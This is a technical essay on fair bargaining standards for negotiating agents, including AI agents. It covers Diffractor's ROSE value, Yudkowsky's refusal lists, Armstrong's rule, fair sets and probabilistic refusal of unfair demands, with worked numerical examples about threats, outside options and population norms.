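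Diffractor's first repair changes the disagreement point. In variable-threat bargaining, A plans to destroy B's units only because it expects B to make a deal. If talks failed, A would rather keep its 1 unit. Diffractor therefore requires the disagreement point to be a correlated equilibrium, in which the players may follow a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, and neither gains by ignoring it. In the ten-unit game with destruction, A's best plan after talks fail is to walk away, which leaves both with 0. Splitting the surplus equally from there gives each player 5 again.

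One difficulty is that a game may have many such fallbacks. In the ten-unit version of Chicken, it is an equilibrium for A to insist and B to yield, which gives A 8 units and B 2. If the agents adopt this as their fallback, no surplus is left to divide, and A gets 8 units by insisting. The reverse equilibrium, in which B insists and A yields, is equally available.

Another difficulty is that a tiny change in an agent's preferences can greatly change its share. Suppose A's developers alter it so that it gains 0.1 units from destroying B's units instead of losing 1. Destruction is now A's sincere best plan if talks fail, so the fallback becomes (0.1, −4) and A's share rises from 5 to 7.05. If A still lost even a hundredth of a unit from destruction, its share would remain 5. One commenter on Diffractor's post raised the related worry that equilibrium fallbacks give agents an extra incentive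 to change their preferences before bargaining, but didn't consider this a strong argument.

The same commenter also defended threat-based disagreement points. An agent that can choose its whole policy in advance can choose to drive straight on in Chicken if bargaining breaks down, and it may have good reason to, so the CoCo value's assumption isn't absurd. The commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what really happens when bargaining fails, so that agents wouldn't reject the standard in favour of open conflict. Since nobody can observe how avoided conflicts would have ended, the commenter proposed allowing for bargaining to fail sometimes and using the observed results.

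### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, does not ask either side to announce a fallback. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". As with the CoCo value, the players can make side payments in a common unit. For two players, the calculation has four steps:

1. One player takes the initiative and chooses a move. It assumes that the other will reply with whatever is best for itself.
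2. The first player offers the second just enough to switch to the reply with the largest total payoff, and keeps the rest. It picks the move for which this remainder is largest.
3. The second player then proposes the plan with the largest total payoff in the whole game. The first player still gets what it secured in step 2, and the second keeps everything above that.
4. The players swap roles, repeat the calculation, and average the two results.

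If *T* is the largest total in the game, and *S*A and *S*B are what A and B can each secure in step 2, then A's ROSE value is *T*/2 + (*S*A − *S*B)/2, and B gets the rest of *T*.

In the hot-dog example, if the first vendor has the initiative, it goes to the beach. The second vendor's best reply is to go there too and earn $100, so the first pays it just enough to make going to the airport no worse and keeps $580 of the $680. If the second vendor has the initiative, it also goes to the beach. The first could earn $300 by joining it there, but the pair would earn $440 if the first went to the airport, so the second can secure the $140 difference. The first vendor then proposes the $680 plan, guarantees the second its $140, and keeps $540. Averaging the two cases gives the first vendor $560 and the second $120. The second vendor gains only $20 by cooperating, compared with $140 under the CoCo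 value.

In return, the ROSE value protects against a certain class of threats. Suppose A combines its move with destroying 4 of B's units. The total and the payoff B could get by replying selfishly both fall by 4. A's surplus is the difference between the two, so A gains nothing from the destruction. Under the CoCo value, by contrast, A's competitive score depends directly on how badly B does.

Diffractor turned this observation into a theorem about games in which each player also has buttons that destroy payoffs, its own or anyone else's, in any amount up to some limit. A player can press a button along with any move, and pressing it has no other effect on payoffs. Adding the buttons doesn't change any player's ROSE value, however high the limits are.

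Our example does not quite meet these conditions. A loses 1 unit when it destroys B's units, while pressing the buttons loses a player nothing. A player with the full set of buttons could reproduce the effect by destroying 4 of B's units and 1 of its own, but A has only this one combination. We can still check the result directly. If A works and destroys nothing, the total is 10 and B's best selfish reply gives B 5, so A can secure 5. If A works and destroys, the total is 5 and B's best selfish reply gives B 1, so A can secure only 4. A therefore does better by destroying nothing. When B has the initiative, A replies in its own interest and won't give up a unit to harm B, so B can also secure 5. The ROSE value is 5 to 5, with or without the power to destroy.

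### Conditional threats

This calculation assumes that A's decision whether to destroy the units doesn't depend on what B does next. But real threats are usually conditional, and Diffractor acknowledges that the theorem does not cover conditional threats.

Suppose the client also allows uneven terms, under which the job pays A 8 units and B 2, and lets B choose the terms. This alone changes nothing, because B prefers the even terms and each agent can still secure 5. Now suppose A can also make a move in which it works but destroys 4 of B's units unless B chooses the uneven terms. B would get 1 from the even terms, −4 from refusing, and 2 from the uneven terms. Its best selfish reply is to give in, so A can secure 10 − 2 = 8. B can still secure only 5 when it has the initiative. A's ROSE value is now 5 + (8 − 5)/2 = 6.5, and B's is 3.5. The conditional threat has brought back the same split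 that Nash's variable threats and the CoCo value produced.

The ROSE value does limit how much a worse threat can gain. If A could destroy 400 units instead of 4, B's best reply would still be worth 2 and A's share would still be 6.5. Under the CoCo value, the power to destroy 400 units while losing 1 would entitle A to 204.5 units from a job worth 10. Under the ROSE value, the gain from a conditional threat is proportional to what the threatener would get if the other side gave in, and the harm only has to be large enough to make giving in the better reply. Diffractor considers this a large improvement on the CoCo value but not immunity to threats, and presents the search for something better as an open problem.

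### Several ROSE points

When agents cannot pay each other in a common unit, the ROSE method uses the slope at each point on the Pareto frontier as an exchange rate between their payoffs. On the lower line of the three-project bargain, A gains 3 units for every 2 that B loses, so A's units get a weight of 2 and B's a weight of 3. An outcome is a ROSE point if both agents fall equally far short of their aspiration payoffs at the local rate. Here that means 2(20 − *x*) = 3(10 − *y*), which gives (12.5, 5) on this line, a fifth answer besides the four in the table.

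The disagreement point affects the ROSE point only through the aspiration payoffs. If failure became much worse for B, but no deal gave A more than 20 or B more than 10, the ROSE point would not move. Diffractor notes that a ROSE point also gives each agent at least as much as it would expect from a coin toss to decide which of them gets its favourite outcome. In the example, the coin toss is worth 10 to A and 5 to B, so the egalitarian point fails this test because it gives A only 8.

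A bargain can have more than one ROSE point. Suppose A's favourite project pays it 10 instead of 20, so that the frontier joins (0, 10), (8, 8) and (10, 0). The bargain is now symmetric, and (8, 8), (5, 8.75) and (8.75, 5) are all ROSE points. The agents prefer different ROSE points, so they still have to bargain over the division.

When there are several ROSE points, Diffractor suggested that the agents treat the choice between them as a new bargain and apply the method again, as often as necessary. Since every ROSE point is at least as good for both agents as a coin toss, each round should raise the worst outcome either can expect and leave less to argue about. A commenter replied that the agents would approach the Pareto frontier without reaching it, and that one obstinate agent could still threaten the whole surplus to win the last small part. Diffractor answered that the agents could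 guarantee the gains from earlier rounds, so that if round three failed they would lose only what was still in dispute, but had not proved that this works.

### The baker who gets one cent

The most telling objection to the ROSE value comes from a commenter's example. Bob has baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice should pay him one cent for it. Bob gains nothing by throwing the loaf away, so a cent is enough to make handing it over his best choice, and Alice keeps the rest of its value.

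The commenter also considered a phone call before Bob bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice is sure to want bread, she would commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she could commit to paying $1.01 regardless, or $2.02 only if she does. Timing therefore matters a great deal, and agents using this standard would have to agree on prices before incurring costs. Even then, Bob's profit is one cent. Kalai and Kalai describe a game with the same structure, in which one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3. The second player pays $2 under the CoCo value, which leaves each player $1 better off, but just over $1 under the ROSE value.

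The baker's cent follows from the same principle that protects against threats. If the loaf is worth $3 to Alice and Bob can only hand it over, Alice gets $3 and Bob gets nothing. Adding a free button that lets Bob destroy up to $3 of Alice's payoff doesn't change these values if the standard ignores such buttons. Adding an option to bin the loaf doesn't change them either, because binning it has the same result as handing it over and then destroying its whole value. If the button is then removed, Bob can affect Alice only by choosing what happens to the loaf. Losing an option should not help him, and he can't end up below zero because he can always decline to lose anything, so Alice still gets $3 and Bob still gets nothing. Diffractor used a general version of this argument to prove that, given these and a few other mild axioms, the ROSE value is the only possible answer when one player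 acts and the other can only pay.

The ten-unit game has the same problem if the client pays all 10 units to A and lets A decide how to share them. B then gets nothing whether it works or refuses, so A can secure all 10 when it has the initiative, while B can secure nothing even when it has the initiative. The ROSE value is 10 to 0, although neither agent could do the job alone. The outcome changes if the agents treat the job as a bargain that both must agree to. Diffractor notes that in such a bargain, a widget worth $5 to one person and $13 to the other would sell for $9, halfway between, as it would under the older standards.

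Any other formula that uses only the payoffs in such a game has the same difficulty. Suppose a second Bob has no bread but can destroy $3 that Alice already owns. Like Bob the baker, he has one choice that leaves Alice with $3 and another that leaves her with nothing, and he gets nothing either way. The two payoff tables are identical, so such a formula must pay both Bobs or neither. The CoCo value gives each of them $1.50, and the ROSE value gives each a cent at most. To pay the baker and refuse the extorter, agents also need to know what Alice would have had if she had never met Bob.

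## Refusing unfair deals so that demanding them does not pay

Even if B has settled on a fairness standard and knows the fair point of every bargain, it still has to decide what to do when another agent asks for more than its fair share. A fixed threshold at the fair point protects B, but both agents lose the whole surplus whenever the other agent makes an unfair demand anyway. Yudkowsky and several commenters on his work looked for policies that protect B equally well and lose less of the surplus.

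### Deals that are worse for both sides

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the first agent considers (12, 12) the fair result of the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma and refuses (9, 14). Yudkowsky then supposes that the second agent sincerely considers (11, 13) fair. (His numbers are only illustrative. Even with lotteries, the second agent can get at most 12.67 in this game if the first gets 11.) If both insist, they defect throughout and get (8, 8). If the first agent gives in, it gives other agents a reason to adopt the same convenient idea of fairness.

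Yudkowsky suggests that the first agent can safely accept (10, 11). It gets 2 less than its fair share, but the second agent gets 11 when it could have had 12 by agreeing to (12, 12), so the second agent gains nothing from its different standard of fairness. The second agent can reason the same way, because it considers 11 fair for the first agent, which gets only 10. Both do better than the 8 they would get by defecting throughout. They could reach this result with a lottery, cooperating throughout with probability 45 percent, playing (9, 14) with probability 20 percent, and otherwise defecting throughout.

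An agent can prepare a list of such deals. Yudkowsky's example begins with the agent's fair point, (100, 100), and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step lowers the list owner's payoff by 2 and the other agent's by 1. The other agent prepares a list from its own fair point, and the two look for a deal that both accept. Yudkowsky suggests ending the list well above the no-deal payoffs if the deals become too lopsided, and falling back to no deal as a last resort. He also warns against adapting the list to each opponent in a way that rewards skewed claims.

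One commenter turned the list into a function that gives, for each payoff the agent might get, the most the agent will let the other have. Suppose that in the ten-unit game A considers 6 for A and 4 for B fair, while B considers 5 each fair. For every unit an agent falls short of its own fair share, it lowers the other's maximum by half a unit. If A gets *x* and B gets *y*, B requires *x* ≤ 5 − (5 − *y*)/2 and A requires *y* ≤ 4 − (6 − *x*)/2. The best pair that satisfies both is (4, 3), so they lose 3 of the 10 units. If they lower the maximum by only a tenth of a unit for each unit of shortfall, they reach about (4.89, 3.89) and lose about 1.2 units.

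A can't gain by exaggerating. With the penalty of a tenth, claiming that 7 to 3 is fair would reduce A's payoff from 4.89 to 4.78, and accepting B's standard would raise it to 5.

### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the result approaches (5, 4), where each agent gets what the other thinks is fair for it. Armstrong proposed this rule in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, it gives (11, 12), which is better for both agents than (10, 11). Armstrong argued that agents cannot do better as long as neither may win more than the other considers its fair share.

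Under Armstrong's rule, however, an agent's standard affects only the other agent's payoff. If the second agent claimed that (9, 14) was fair, the result would be (9, 12). The second agent would still get 12 and the first would lose 2, so the second has no reason either to lie or to be honest. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that maximize their own payoff and break ties by choosing the worst outcome for the other side. Pirates are rational by the usual definition, which does not determine how an agent breaks ties. An agent that mildly enjoys other agents' losses would behave the same way, and so might one with slight noise in its decisions. Yudkowsky's list gives all of these agents a reason to be honest, even if the penalty for lying is tiny.

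Another commenter worried that if one agent can change the other's payoff without lowering its own, it can threaten to change its idea of fairness. Armstrong agreed, particularly if the agents can negotiate first, but replied that every system has this weakness. He said this holds even if one agent is chosen at random as dictator, because each could threaten to be a worse dictator unless the other made concessions.

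The right penalty size depends on what the agents know about each other. The commenter who invented the pirates called penalties "training wheels" for cooperation, and expected them to approach zero among very intelligent agents that can read each other's decision procedures. Among agents that trust each other less, a larger penalty discourages malice better, but two honest agents lose more when they disagree.

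An agent might also refuse to take part in such a procedure. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 essay by DiGiovanni, imagines an AI called Clippy that expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down if they have no procedure for avoiding conflict. Clippy reasons that exchanging lists would make conflict less dangerous for Friendly, which would then demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never occurred. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, still treats verifying such counterfactual behaviour as an open problem.

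The agenda also connects Yudkowsky's idea to a later formal result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who studied programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. Under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the ten-unit game of Chicken, every efficient outcome gives each agent at least 2, so two insistent agents would end at (2, 2) or better instead of (0, 0). An agent that gives in to an insistent opponent also gets 2, so a fallback of (2, 2) doesn't reward insisting. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that renegotiation guarantees nothing above this minimum.

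### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 technical post, generalises Yudkowsky's rule to any number of players. Each player chooses a probability for each of its possible actions and has a fair set, which contains all the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. This "fair" set can include outcomes in which the player exploits others.

Each player's fair set must satisfy three conditions. Whatever the others do, the player must have at least one acceptable response, meaning one that doesn't leave it feeling exploited. Any mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable. If the others change their behaviour slightly, some response close to each previously acceptable one must be acceptable. The players then choose from the outcomes that lie in everyone's fair set. They pick one that can't be swapped for another of these outcomes to make one player better off without making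 someone else worse off.

The post proves that the players' fair sets always share at least one outcome. The proof combines the players' response rules into one and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees an outcome where every player's behaviour is among its own acceptable responses. Any such outcome lies in every fair set. To get one that is Pareto optimal within the shared set, we can select the outcomes that are best for the first player, then the best of those for the second, and so on.

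In one example, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each player thinks it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always does, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit its own payoff falls below 1.1, a player lowers the most it will let the other get by 0.1, starting from 0.8. In the best outcome that is in both players' fair sets, each cooperates about 77 percent of the time and gets about 0.77, so the agents keep about three quarters of what full cooperation would give them even though their demands are incompatible.

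The theorem does not guarantee a good result. If each player in this game feels exploited whenever it cooperates more than half as often as the other, the only outcome both accept is one where neither ever cooperates. The theorem also does not protect a player with undemanding standards. *Cooperative Oracles* includes a player that always cooperates and considers this fair. Every outcome where that player always cooperates is then Pareto optimal, and the procedure does not specify which of them to choose, so the other player may cooperate every time or never.

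### Refusing with a probability

B can't always find a deal that is slightly worse for both sides. In the ultimatum game, it can only accept or refuse. It can still refuse at random, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post calculated how often it would need to. Suppose the other agent insists on a deal that gives B 11 and itself 13, and a refusal leaves each with 8. B accepts with probability 80 percent. The other agent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as if it had agreed to 12 each. B expects 10.4, less than the 11 it would get under Armstrong's rule, because a failed deal wastes more than one that is slightly worse for both sides.

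Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference article, and later in his web novel *planecrash*, where children learn it while dividing sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the scene but changes the amount to 10 dollars.

Let *F* be the share that B considers fair for the proposer A, and let *D* be the share that A demands. If B accepts with probability *p*, A expects to get *pD*. An unfair demand leaves A worse off than a fair one if *pD* is less than *F*, so B should choose *p* < *F*/*D*. B also wants to lose as few deals as possible, so it accepts with a probability just under *F*/*D*.

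If A offers B 4 of the 10 units and demands 6, B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. *Ultimatum Game* rounds this to 83 percent, which gives A an expected 4.98 units and B 3.32. If A offers only 1 unit and demands 9, B accepts with a probability just under 5/9. B therefore accepts even this offer more than half the time, but A gains nothing by making it because its expected share is still just under 5 units.

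The probability must be just under 5/6 for the same reason that Yudkowsky's list includes a small penalty. At exactly 5/6, A would expect 5 units from either offer, and a pirate would choose the unfair one. In Yudkowsky's version, B's safety margin also grows with the demand, so A expects slightly less the more it asks for.

When the agents differ only slightly over what is fair, probabilistic refusal loses much less of the surplus than a fixed threshold does. Every successful deal yields the full 10 units, so on average the agents keep a fraction *p* of the surplus, or about *F*/*D*. When A's developers put the fair division at 5.1 to 4.9, a fixed threshold left both agents with nothing, but under probabilistic refusal B accepts about 98 percent of the time.

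B sees a similar improvement against the earlier mixture of proposers. The three quarters that adapt to B's policy now offer 5, and the offers of 4 from the rest are worth about 3.33 to B on average. B gets about 4.58 overall, compared with at most 4 under a fixed threshold. Only about one deal in 24 fails.

Another simple policy is for B to accept with a probability equal to the fraction offered. This gives A the right incentive, because A's expected payoff is highest when it offers half, but B refuses far too often. The table shows B's chance of accepting and its expected payoff under each policy, ignoring the small safety margin.

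| Offer to B | Fixed threshold of 5 | Probability equal to the fraction offered | Probability *F*/*D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100%, 5 units | 50%, 2.5 units | 100%, 5 units |
| 4 | 0%, 0 units | 40%, 1.6 units | 83%, 3.33 units |
| 3 | 0%, 0 units | 30%, 0.9 units | 71%, 2.14 units |
| 2 | 0%, 0 units | 20%, 0.4 units | 62.5%, 1.25 units |
| 1 | 0%, 0 units | 10%, 0.1 units | 56%, 0.56 units |

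People refuse low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. *Ultimatum Game* quotes acceptance rates of 79 percent for 4-dollar offers, 45 percent for 3-dollar offers and 20 percent for 1-dollar offers. At these rates, a proposer who offers 4 dollars gets 4.74 dollars on average, close to what the rule would give, while one who offers 1 dollar gets only 1.80. Refusing this often may make sense if some other responders give in easily.

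A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that a fixed threshold gives a rational proposer the same incentive to offer a fair split, while a published probability lets an optimistic proposer hope that an unfair offer will be accepted. The objection is correct if A reads B's policy and chooses its best reply, because A then offers 5 under either policy and neither agent loses anything. Probabilistic refusal helps when A makes an unfair offer anyway, either by mistake or because it has a different standard of fairness. But it gives B a much smaller safety margin. Demanding 6 loses A 5 units under a fixed threshold and an average of 0.02 under Yudkowsky's rule, so the demand could look profitable if A slightly overestimates B's willingness to accept.

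### The rule still needs a fair point

A comment on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* derives the same limit for an equal split and adds that a responder could use such probabilities to demand more than half. Suppose B declares that A deserves only 2 units and accepts any larger demand *D* with probability just under 2/*D*. A's best reply is to offer B 8 units, so the same mathematics now lets B exploit A.

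A can defend itself in the same way, by agreeing to B's demand for 8 units with a probability just under 5/8 and otherwise making an offer that B will refuse. B then expects slightly less than 5 units, so it would have done better to accept an even split. *Ultimatum Game* describes a responder that accepts nothing below 9 dollars. If the proposer offers 9 dollars half the time and 1 dollar otherwise, the responder expects 4.50 dollars. Probabilistic refusal can therefore protect either side's idea of a fair split, but it can't determine which idea is right.

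Being tougher than necessary can also leave a responder worse off. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder should not accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered, in the hope of getting almost everything. The proposer's best reply would be to offer two thirds of the money, but the responder would accept only 44 percent of the time and average 2.96 dollars out of 10, well below an even split.

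### Threats and costly refusals

The formula *F*/*D* assumes that A gets nothing if B refuses. Let *R* be what A gets after a refusal. A then expects *pD* + (1 − *p*)*R* from its demand, and this is less than *F* if

*p* < (*F* − *R*)/(*D* − *R*).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, *F* is 12, *D* is 13 and *R* is 8, which gives the commenter's limit of 80 percent.

The general formula also covers games where refusing can leave a player with a loss instead of zero. In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 units in a crash. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 5 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If the drivers treat a coin toss as the fair way to decide who swerves, each gets an average of 2. When one driver is determined to go straight, the other should swerve with a probability just under (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97 percent.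 At 97 percent, the aggressive driver gets an average of 1.85 units, less than from the coin toss.

Against an aggressive driver, the other driver expects to lose 3.97 units. It would lose 100 if it never swerved and only 1 if it always swerved, but always swerving would encourage more drivers to be aggressive. Refusing to swerve on rare occasions is enough to deter aggression here because a crash is so bad for the aggressor. However, a 3 percent chance of disaster may still be unacceptable, and the units have to reflect how bad the disaster would be.

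When Alice threatens Bob, her *F* is 10,000 dollars, her *D* is 11,000 and her *R* is 9,500, so Bob can pay with a probability of just under 500/1,500, or one third, without making the threat profitable. If she threatens him anyway, he keeps about 3,000 dollars on average, whereas he would lose everything if he never paid. If pressing the button cost her nothing, *R* would equal *F* and the limit would be zero, because any chance of Bob paying would reward her for the threat.

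### Second offers

So far, B's refusal has ended the negotiation. If A can make another offer after a refusal, A can exploit an agent that judges each offer separately. Suppose A demands 9 units and, if B refuses, proposes an even split, which B always accepts. If B accepted the first offer half the time, A would average 7 units and B 3. If B accepted it with probability 5/9, the most the rule allows, A would average 7.22 and B 2.78. A can do even better by lowering its demand one unit at a time, from 9 to 5. A then averages 8.33 of the 10 units, even though each of B's decisions follows the rule.

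B wrongly treats *R* as zero. After the first refusal, A still expects 5 units from the next offer, so *R* is 5 and the permitted probability is zero. As long as a fair deal is certain to remain available, B must refuse every unfair offer that comes before it.

Rejecting all unfair offers after its first refusal would not close the loophole for B, because A's next offer is fair. B could instead end the negotiation after any refusal. This removes A's advantage, but the agents also lose later deals that both would have wanted, for example because A tried its alternative and found it worse than expected, or because one of them learned something new about the value of the job.

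A third way is for B to accept later fair offers less often. If B accepts the opening demand for 9 units with probability 1/3, it can accept a later even split with a probability just under 60 percent. A then expects slightly less than 9/3 + (2/3) × 0.6 × 5 = 5 units. But B would have to refuse a fair offer about two times in five, which would look like spite to a proposer that was only correcting an error.

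B usually does better to save the random choice for the final offer. It can turn down all early proposals, explain its policy, and make counteroffers until A won't move. It then accepts or refuses A's last offer at random, and a refusal ends the talks. This works only if B can tell that the offer is final. If A returns with a better offer, B often cannot know whether A has learned something or was testing B. New information that B can check, such as a published change in the client's price, gives it a safer reason to reopen the talks.

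B can accept unfair demands more often if delay shrinks the surplus. Suppose the surplus falls to 8 units before A can make a second offer, so an even split gives A 4. *R* is then 4, and B can accept an opening demand for 9 units with a probability just under 1/5.

### Other partners and outside options

An agent penalised for demanding an unfair deal may be able to make up the loss by trading with somebody else. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2013 post, a seller offers a buyer half as many paperclips at a lower price than the seller considers fair, believing that the smaller quantity leaves the buyer worse off. But the buyer can get the same offer from another seller and end up with all the paperclips it wanted for less money. The seller therefore has to count what the buyer can get elsewhere when deciding whether the deal is worse for the buyer.

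If B refuses, A's finding a new partner is equivalent to making B another offer. If A can move freely from agent to agent, and each accepts a demand for 9 units with a probability just under 5/9, one will soon accept. A then gets almost 9 units on average, even though B and the others each follow the formula for an isolated ultimatum game. To prevent this, they need to include A's next opportunity in *R* or ensure that searching for another partner reduces A's payoff.

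Even an ordinary outside option changes the calculation. If A can earn 2 units alone, the surplus is 8, and dividing the gains equally gives A 6 units and B 4. Suppose A demands 8. Under the simple formula, B could accept with probability 6/8, but A would then expect 6.5 units rather than 6, because it still earns 2 when B refuses. The correct upper limit on B's probability of accepting is (6 − 2)/(8 − 2), or two thirds.

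A has an incentive to exaggerate its outside option, because a better one raises the share that B considers fair for A and means A loses less each time B refuses. If B can't verify the option, it must decide whether to believe A, and the refusal formula doesn't settle that.

### Unknown payoffs

B often does not know how much A stands to gain. *Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a car worth 5,000 dollars to its only seller and 8,000 to the only buyer. If they split the gain equally, the price is 6,500. If the buyer offers 5,300, it keeps 2,700 of the 3,000-dollar surplus. The seller should then accept with a probability just under 5/9, the same as for an offer of 1 unit out of 10.

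Now suppose the car might be worth only 5,600 dollars to the buyer, which would make 5,300 the fair price. If the seller always accepts 5,300 from anyone who claims to value the car at 5,600, a buyer who values it at 8,000 will make the same claim. The seller can prevent this by accepting 5,300 with a probability just under 5/9, whoever offers it. But it then also loses the sale more than four times out of nine when the buyer is honest and has offered a fair price.

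Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always reach the Pareto frontier and also give agents no incentive to lie about their payoffs. *Ultimatum Game* describes this result as the reason for Yudkowsky's proposal, which gives up a small part of the surplus to keep the incentives right. With the car, the necessary loss isn't small, because the two possible buyers are so different.

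A cautious agent can work out the limit for every set of payoffs it considers possible and use the lowest. If Bob knows only that pressing the button would cost Alice between 100 and 500 dollars, he should pay with a probability of at most 1/11 instead of 1/3. If he can't rule out that it would cost her nothing, he should never pay. He should also never pay if he knows nothing about her payoffs but is sure that he faces a threat and not a warning or a natural danger. An opponent that commits first may try to disguise its threat as one of these.

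Caution makes Bob harder to exploit, but he loses more when somebody carries out a threat. His caution also gives honest counterparts a reason to disclose their payoffs. A buyer that can prove the car is worth only 5,600 dollars to it can get the fair price every time.

### More than two parties

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post asked how his rule would work with more than two players, and whether some should be allowed to do better than fair at the expense of others. Fair sets guarantee that some outcome is acceptable to every player, but leave the second question open.

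Random refusal also hurts players who have done nothing wrong. Suppose A, B and C must all agree on how to divide 12 units, and 4 each is fair. A proposes 6 for itself, 4 for B and 2 for C. To make this demand unprofitable, C accepts with a probability just under 4/6. B asked only for its fair share, but its expected payoff falls from 4 to about 2.67. B could protect itself by persuading A to change the proposal before C responds.

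Several responders may also refuse too often. Suppose A proposes 6 units for itself and 3 each for B and C, who each accept with a probability just under 2/3. If they decide independently, the deal succeeds only about 4/9 of the time, and A again expects about 2.67 units. B and C could deter A with far fewer refusals by using the same random draw, or by each accepting about 82 percent of the time, but they would have to coordinate before A made its offer.

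Another commenter suggested giving what would be wasted to a third agent, C. If A considers a 6 to 4 split fair and B considers 5 to 5 fair, A gets 5, B gets 4, and C gets the unit that Armstrong's rule would have wasted. But C then benefits from disagreement and could bribe A to exaggerate. If A claimed that 7 to 3 was fair, B would get only 3 and C would get 2. The commenter proposed giving agents slightly less when they disagree, or involving so many third parties that bribery becomes impractical. The method fails when everyone has to join the same deal, because nobody is left to receive the surplus.

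### Checking the random choice

Probabilistic refusal depends on B refusing when it would rather accept. Once A has offered 4 units, B gains by accepting, even if its random draw came out as a refusal. If A suspects that B will ignore the draw or draw again, A will demand 6 units. In a program game, A can inspect the instructions that B will follow, but A also needs to know that B's source of random numbers is genuine.

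*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its author's use of the method at work. Before a performance review, he told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the highest rating, but that the chance would fall to 90 percent after an average rating and 50 percent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He received an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. He didn't let his boss see the roll because, if he had lost, it would have revealed early that he was leaving. A commenter warned that a workplace less used to quantitative risk might regard this as a nasty trick and stop trusting him.

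One proposal is to make the draw checkable with a hash, a short code computed from a secret number that others can't feasibly recover from the code. B could publish the hash before A makes its offer and reveal the secret number afterwards, so that A could confirm B had not changed it. B might still choose a convenient number at the start, so A can send a random number of its own with the offer, after seeing B's hash, and the agents can combine the two numbers to determine the draw.

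B can use the draw to set a secret threshold before it looks at the offer, which makes it clear that its choice does not depend on its reaction to a particular offer. The commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* notes that any sensible list of acceptance probabilities is equivalent to a threshold drawn at random. In the ten-unit game, just under half of these thresholds would be 0 and the rest would lie between 0 and 5. But a hash only proves afterwards whether B obeyed the draw. To stop B from accepting a deal it should refuse, the agents need a binding commitment, or B must care enough about its reputation.

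The agents may also disagree about what A demanded. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a claimant whose demand the responder sees only imperfectly. Conflict then sometimes happens even though both sides know each other's preferences, and it becomes more likely as observation gets noisier. If the game repeats, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also sees the signal the responder acts on, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. Two AI agents should therefore keep a shared record of the offer as B received it, as well as a record of the random draw.

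## Why the defence depends on how many agents follow it

If A can read B's policy before making an offer and sees that B refuses unfair offers, A will offer B a fair share. But A may know only that B runs on a widely used model, or that most agents it met recently gave in. A then bases its demand on what agents like B usually do, so B's protection depends on how those agents behave.

The argument for a shared norm has three premises:

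1. Proposers adapt. They demand whatever earns them the most, given the responses they expect.
2. Refusing costs the refuser something immediately. If A offers 2 units, B gives up 2 units by refusing.
3. The benefit comes later, from proposers who have learned to expect refusals and therefore offer more. Most of this benefit goes to other responders.

B gains little by being the only responder to refuse unfair offers. Suppose A meets one of 100 responders at random and can't tell them apart. If only B refuses, the average acceptance rate falls by at most one percentage point, which seldom changes A's best demand. If all 100 refuse, A offers 5 units instead of 2 and every responder gains. The argument doesn't apply to a proposer that never adapts, such as an old program whose developers fixed its demand at 8 units.

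B might gain immediately from refusing if A is a rival and B cares only about doing better than average. However, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, point out that in a group of *N* players this reasoning justifies refusing only offers below 1/*N* of the sum. In a group of 100, B should still accept anything above a tenth of a unit.

### The tipping point

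Suppose a share *e* of responders are easy targets, who accept an 8 to 2 split outright. The others follow the norm and refuse often enough that A expects *v* units when it demands 8 from them. Everyone accepts an even split. If A can't tell the responders apart, demanding 8 is better than offering 5 to 5 when

8*e* + (1 − *e*)*v* > 5, or *e* > (5 − *v*)/(8 − *v*).

| Norm followers' chance of accepting 2 units | What A expects from them (*v*) | Share of easy targets at which demanding 8 pays |
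|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.9 | 3% |
| 50% | 4 | 25% |
| 0% | 0 | 62.5% |

The mildest policy in the table wastes the least when an agent makes an unfair demand anyway, but it stops working once about one responder in thirty is an easy target. The safety margin in the refusal rule could be tiny when A knew exactly whom it faced. Now it has to be large enough to offset the responders who don't follow the rule.

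Norm followers who know the share of easy targets, *e*, can adjust how often they accept a demand for 8. To keep the demand unprofitable, they must accept it with a probability below (5/8 − *e*)/(1 − *e*). This limit is 62.5 percent if there are no easy targets, 58 percent if a tenth of responders are easy targets, and 25 percent if half are. If more than 62.5 percent are easy targets, even refusing every time doesn't deter A.

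If easy targets accept anything, a larger demand becomes worthwhile with fewer of them. If A still expects 4.9 units from norm followers when it demands 9, the tipping point falls from 3.2 to 2.4 percent. This is a reason for increasing the safety margin as the demand grows.

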